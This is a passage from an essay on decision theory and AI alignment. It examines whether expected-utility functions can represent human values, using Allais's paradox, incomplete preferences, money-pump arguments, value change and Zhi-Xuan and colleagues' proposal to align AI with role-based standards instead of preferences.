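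- A person makes decisions by consulting something like a utility function.

Someone's preferences could satisfy the axioms even if she never thought about utilities, just as a cyclist can balance without knowing any physics. Someone else might add up pros and cons on paper before every decision and still have inconsistent preferences.

### Why some utility function always fits

Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. We could explain this by saying she prefers apples, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a utility function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits just as well. We can construct such a function for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions a creature that just twitches, which we could describe as wanting precisely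 those twitches. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded that a system needn't have goals in the ordinary sense just because some utility function fits it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound, but draws a closer link between consistency and goals than Shah does.

Functions like these make the idea of a small value gap useless. If a second shopper buys eleven apples and two oranges, her function gives 0 to the sequence that gets 1 from the first shopper's function. This measure puts the two shoppers as far apart as possible, even though their tastes are probably almost identical.

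The claim that a utility function fits someone becomes more interesting if we limit what the function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that cares only about the final state of the world. Suppose you can drive between Oakland, San Francisco and San Jose each day, and you care only about where you are on the last night. Whichever city you start in, you stay there. Staying can be the best choice in both Oakland and San Francisco only if the two cities are equally good. The same goes for San Jose, so the only utility function that fits makes all three cities equally good.

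The general proof works backwards from the last day, valuing each place by the best final state you can still reach from it. It assumes there is no uncertainty, and it requires knowing what you would do from several starting points. The result also holds only if you care about nothing but the final state. If you dislike driving, for example, staying put makes sense. If we can attach any reward to each step, every pattern of behaviour is again optimal for some set of rewards.

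People often care about how an outcome comes about. Someone who has promised to visit a friend in Oakland has a reason to go there that she wouldn't otherwise have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward function that adds up the value of each moment can't easily express this, unless the description of each moment includes earlier promises. So we have to decide which features of an outcome can count before we can test whether a utility function fits, and the apparent size of a difference in values will depend on that decision.

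### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries and sure outcomes satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility.

- Completeness: for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good for you as B.
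- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the theorem gives designers of AI systems a theoretical justification for representing people's preferences with a single number, although real preferences change over time and depend on culture and psychology in ways the theorem doesn't account for.

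### Allais and the price of certainty

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in the early 1950s. In one version, you choose between options A and B, then between C and D, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what you win.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
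| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and then choose D over C. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so by independence those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Savage made the choices Allais expected, then changed his mind when he set the gambles out by ticket. Other people keep their original choices after looking at the same table.

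No utility function over amounts of money fits choosing both A and D. Psychologists and economists have proposed models, such as prospect theory, in which people don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose Ella and Sam agree about the odds and both assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. Sam maximises expected utility. Ella starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each step up in utility, multiplied by the square of her chance of doing at least that well. For example, B gives her a 99 percent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so she values it at 0.99² + 0.1².

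| | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | B and D |
| Ella | 1 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.020 | A and D |

Ella and Sam disagree about A and B although they have the same utilities and the same credences, so swapping either between them would change nothing. A researcher who asked only about A and B, and assumed that both people maximise expected utility, would wrongly infer that Ella values $5 million less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million, and that Sam values it more than 1.1 times as much.

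A small difference in values still guarantees small regret between two people who both treat risk as Ella does. Raising the utility of every prize by ε raises her valuation of any gamble by exactly ε, so the earlier proof that regret is at most 2ε still holds. But the proof doesn't cover Ella and Sam. Their utilities are identical, so ε is 0, yet Sam would lose 0.09 by his own standard if he followed her choice of A.

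### Options that people can't rank

Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is doubtful even as an ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. That is different from finding them equally good, because then an extra £100 in either country would make her prefer that country.

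Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies as evidence that people can't rank some options against each other. Aumann showed that a utility function can still match every preference a person does have. But the function also ranks the options she can't, and many different functions fit her preferences equally well.

Suppose Nadia can't settle on an exact weight for the library in the town's £100,000 budget. She accepts any weight from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest of the weight on the pool, and Tom accepts any from 0.43 to 0.53. If value is linear in spending, neither can rank any split above another, since each split is better on some of the weights they accept and worse on others. If Nadia then funds only the library and Tom funds only the pool, their choices don't show that they have different values. The gap between their weights could be anything from 0 to 0.12, depending on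 which weights we compare. Neither has to regret following the other's budget, because it is at least as good as their own on some of the weights they accept.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people's preferences between two bets could depend on how researchers asked. One bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets had almost the same average payoff. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants set a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

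One explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, and give more weight to the odds when they choose. On this view, they construct a preference when asked rather than look up one they already have, so their answer depends on the question.

If researchers asked Iris to choose between the bets and Karl to price them, they might find a value gap between two people who would have answered every question identically. Asking both the same question avoids this error, but it doesn't tell us which question reveals their values. The effect of how we ask also limits how small a gap we can measure. If changing the question moves each person's weight on the library by 0.05, then a difference of 0.02 between Nadia and Tom could disappear or change direction when we change the question.

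### Duties and commitments

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If it upsets you to learn that someone is being tortured, you have sympathy for them, and helping them makes you feel better. If you would act to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, whether or not it upsets you, your motive is commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect to be worse for them.

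Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. He says the small one, and the second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, then. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he wanted it, and he is annoyed that his friend wasn't polite too.

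We can put politeness into a utility function by treating "the small apple, taken politely" as a different outcome from "the small apple, left over". The function then describes what the boy will choose, but it no longer measures how well things go for him. To know whether two people are near-aligned, we also need to know whether they act from sympathy or commitment. Two nurses might both keep every promise to their patients, one because she hates to disappoint them and the other because she thinks promises bind her. They will act differently when a patient has died and can no longer be disappointed.

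An absolute duty also violates continuity. If no sum of money could make up for taking a bribe, then you should refuse a fortune that comes with even a one-in-a-billion chance that you will take one. Few people's duties are absolute in this sense, since most of us accept a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian to drive to a restaurant. But if one official would refuse any bribe and another would accept £50 million, no finite number measures the gap between them, although they may behave identically for their whole careers.

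### Whether inconsistent people lose out

One could reply that these violations are mistakes and that people would correct them if they saw the cost. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose you prefer San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If you start in San Jose and pay $20 for each taxi ride to a city you prefer, you will spend $60 to end up back in San Jose. Philosophers call such a cycle a money pump.

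Many writers on AI have concluded from such examples that anyone whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility maximisation is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse by their own standards than another they could have followed. They call the results that supposedly prove this "coherence theorems".

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that people who violate the axioms of expected utility theory end up worse off. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from the axioms, so it doesn't show what happens to people who violate one. Other arguments are meant to show that these people end up worse off, but Thornley thinks those arguments fail for the completeness axiom.

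Suppose Hana can't rank a teaching job against running a pottery studio, and still couldn't if the teaching job paid £500 less. She gives up an offer of the teaching job for the studio, then gives up the studio for the same teaching job at the lower salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost £500. Thornley's solution is never to accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this rule, Hana can still give up the better-paid teaching job for the studio, but she must then refuse the lower-paid one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite later work by Petersen showing that a rule of this kind protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They add that the most extensive version of the money-pump argument, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, uses completeness to derive the other axioms, so losing completeness weakens the case for all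 of them.

Even if the rule makes Hana behave more and more like someone with complete preferences, as a critic might object, her refusal of the lower-paid job still doesn't tell us how she values the two careers. An onlooker will think she prefers the studio, but she could just as easily have kept the teaching job.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* replies that the argument doesn't need traders or swindlers, because ordinary life involves enough choices for inconsistency to leave people worse off. This is convincing for someone who cares mainly about a distant result, such as her savings at retirement. But the theorem treats whatever people choose as what they prefer, so it can't represent Hana's inability to rank the two careers. It also works only if we already know that the final result is what matters. In an example from AI Impacts, an airline boasts that it money-pumped you because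 you paid to fly somewhere and then paid to fly home, but you aren't worried because you wanted the trip.

People who make Allais's choices face a different money pump. Suppose they have an 11 percent chance of reaching a second round, where a switch decides whether they get $1 million for certain or a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. Before the first round, they might pay a dollar to set the switch to the gamble. If they reach the second round, they might pay another dollar to set it back to the certain $1 million. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* compares this to the supposedly safe trades of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which depended on a statistical model and failed in the 1990s. Likewise, the pump is a sure loss only if everyone agrees about the odds. Someone who thinks the switch changes the odds may have a good reason to pay. People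 who make Allais's choices could also foresee the second payment and refuse to make the first.

There is a strong argument against circular preferences, but only a weak one that everyone should be able to rank every pair of options. Even someone who accepts all the axioms may not be able to follow them, because for many utility functions, finding the best choice would take an impractical amount of computation. People have the most reason to make their preferences consistent when they make similar choices often and can see their losses, as professional traders do. They get much less practice with choices about careers or marriage.

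### Whether values stay still long enough to compare

Even if someone's preferences were consistent today, they might change by next year. Some changes come from learning facts, and these affect only instrumental values. But people also adapt to what is available, drift without noticing, or deliberately take up an art so that they will come to love it. A person might feel certain that she values independence for its own sake, then join a well-run orchestra and discover that she had wanted it only to avoid bad conductors. Until then, neither she nor anyone else could have known that this value was instrumental.

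Scott Alexander argued in a 2018 essay that fundamental value differences are less fundamental than they look. If one person wants to help the world's poor and another thinks a country should look after its own citizens first, more facts about foreign aid may not resolve their disagreement. But most people find both ideas somewhat appealing, and experience and argument can change how much weight they give each. Such a difference in values is real, because it changes what people do, but we should measure it at a particular date and not assume it is permanent.

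People's values might converge if they thought about them for long enough. Carlsmith separates this claim from value fragility, which is about what happens when someone optimises a settled set of values, so either could be true without the other.

| | Reflection brings similar people together | Reflection leaves them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Value is fragile | After reflection, each would welcome the other's ideal future | Each would find the other's ideal future nearly worthless |
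| Value is not fragile | After reflection, each would welcome the other's ideal future | Each would find a lot to like in the other's ideal future |

So the conclusion that you couldn't trust a close friend with unlimited power requires both claims. It also assumes your friend would end up with values definite enough to optimise. If those values still contradicted one another, it wouldn't be clear what it would mean to optimise them.

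In a Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against expecting people to converge on exactly the right moral view and act on it. They accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts, but they think people's values differ more than today's agreement suggests. Most people want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal, and they also have reasons to conform. For example, Mormon leaders had long endorsed polygamy but gave it up in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

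They also point out that people haven't done much moral reflection yet. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres, whatever direction each takes, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

The comparison assumes that reflection doesn't draw people toward the same values. If it did, people who started far apart would end up agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, for a reason that depends on whether there are moral facts. If there aren't, people have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far from their current views they are willing to go. Two people who both came to believe that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which pleasures are best.

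If there are moral facts, people's moral views are more likely to converge, but the truth might seem so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it. Suppose you suspect that after years of ethical reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests mattered more than a stranger's. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. People with AI advisers might likewise ask for help pursuing the views they already have, as politicians do when they hire advisers who share theirs.

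This is a good case against expecting exact agreement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nearly ideal future requires because it is a narrow target. It is much weaker evidence on whether reflection would shrink ordinary disagreements, such as how much a town should spend on its library. The trend towards liberal values over the past two centuries doesn't settle that either, because it could have been caused by better reasoning or by trade, industrialisation or the outcomes of a few wars.

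### Values as beliefs about the good

If there are moral facts, we might think that valuing something just means believing it is good. Every difference in values would then be a difference in belief, and two people with different aims would disagree about ethics much as Anna and Ben disagree about floods.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that this view conflicts with the standard theory of how beliefs change. On the simplest version of the view, how much you want something equals your credence that it would be good. Suppose Anna has the following credences about the flood wall.

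| | Building it would be good | Building it wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council will build it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The council won't build it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that building the wall would be good is 0.6, so on this view her desire for the wall is 0.6. A friend she trusts then tells her that the council will build the wall, or building it would be good, or both. This rules out the bottom right-hand cell. The other three add up to 0.8, so her credence that building the wall would be good rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

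Her desire for the wall shouldn't change, though. In Jeffrey's theory, her desire is the average value of the ways things might go if the council builds the wall, weighted by their probabilities. The friend's message hasn't eliminated any of these possibilities or changed their relative probabilities, so the average is still 0.6. (This uses a fixed scale of value, rather than the earlier one on which old news always counts as 0.) Her desire no longer equals her belief, so the view is false in this simple form.

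The philosopher Huw Price replied that we should instead compare Anna's desire with her credence that building the wall would be good, given that the council builds it. That credence was 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, before the message and stayed 0.6 afterwards. Lewis's argument therefore rules out one precise version of the view but does not show that desires have nothing to do with beliefs about the good.

A simpler reason to distinguish values from beliefs about what is good is that these beliefs may not motivate people. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but feel little urge to do so. Some philosophers would say they don't really believe it, because sincere moral belief always motivates to some extent. Others think someone can be fully convinced and still unmoved. If so, two people could agree completely about what is good and still differ in their values, because only one of them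 cares about it.

### Aligning AI with roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that AI developers shouldn't treat preferences as basic. In their model, a person makes a decision in three stages. First, she judges the options by several standards, such as beauty, health or honesty. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she uses the result to decide what to do.

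Two people can differ at any of these stages. If Anna and Ben are choosing a care home for their father, they might disagree about what counts as dignity, or agree about that but disagree about how much safety to give up for it. Or they might agree about both and choose differently because only one of them had time to visit all the homes. A utility function can represent the choice each of them makes, but it doesn't show which of these differences led to it.

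Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest treating people's apparent mistakes as sensible ways of saving time and attention. Habits, for example, save us from planning every journey to work. This might help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from mistakes, because it gives us a reason to expect some mistakes more than others.

They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and are agreed on by those affected, rather than try to satisfy anyone's preferences as such. They think developers already do something like this. When a company pays people to compare a chatbot's answers, it usually asks which answer is more helpful or truthful, and people can judge that without saying which one they would like to receive. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and adds that current training methods treat people's preferences as if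 everyone had the same ones and they never changed.

In their account, a good assistant would help someone decide whether to emigrate by explaining what life would be like in each country, without pretending to know which was better. It would let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and would refuse to help them hurt others. An assistant that maximised one fixed utility function would have to rank the two countries, and might then steer the person towards its answer.

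This approach handles incomplete and changing preferences better, but it requires people to agree about what makes a good assistant, and they may have value gaps about that too. Even a written standard leaves room for differences, as Zhang and colleagues found when models meant to follow the same specification gave conflicting answers.

### Where a utility function is good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale often works in narrow settings. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. We can then treat them as having a utility function for that kind of decision without assuming it extends to the rest of their lives.

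| If we want to | A utility function | Reasons and role standards |
|---|---|---|
| Predict familiar, repeated choices | Usually works well | Add little |
| Limit the loss from a small difference in weights | Gives a numerical bound | Give no number |
| Help someone with a choice between very different lives | Invents a ranking they may not have | Work better |
| Predict how someone will treat a new kind of case | Can mislead if it fits only past choices | Work better if we know their reasons |
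| Decide what an assistant may do for its user | Leaves out duties to other people | Work better |

Some commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* defend using utility functions more broadly. One argues that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so a consistent approximation is a reasonable compromise. Prospect theory predicts people's choices better, but the commenter doesn't think it predicts them well enough to be a basic assumption of AI alignment, and knows of no arguments for it like those for expected utility. This is a good argument for utility as a standard that people might accept after thinking about their choices, but it doesn't show that they already have a utility function.

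Another commenter describes what an approximation can get wrong. He loves his children and likes chocolate. He is sometimes upset with his children and doesn't want them around, but he almost always wants chocolate. A system that treated the consistency of a desire as a sign of its importance would overvalue the chocolate. To avoid this, it would have to ignore some of his moods, and he says he doesn't know how to write a general rule for which ones.
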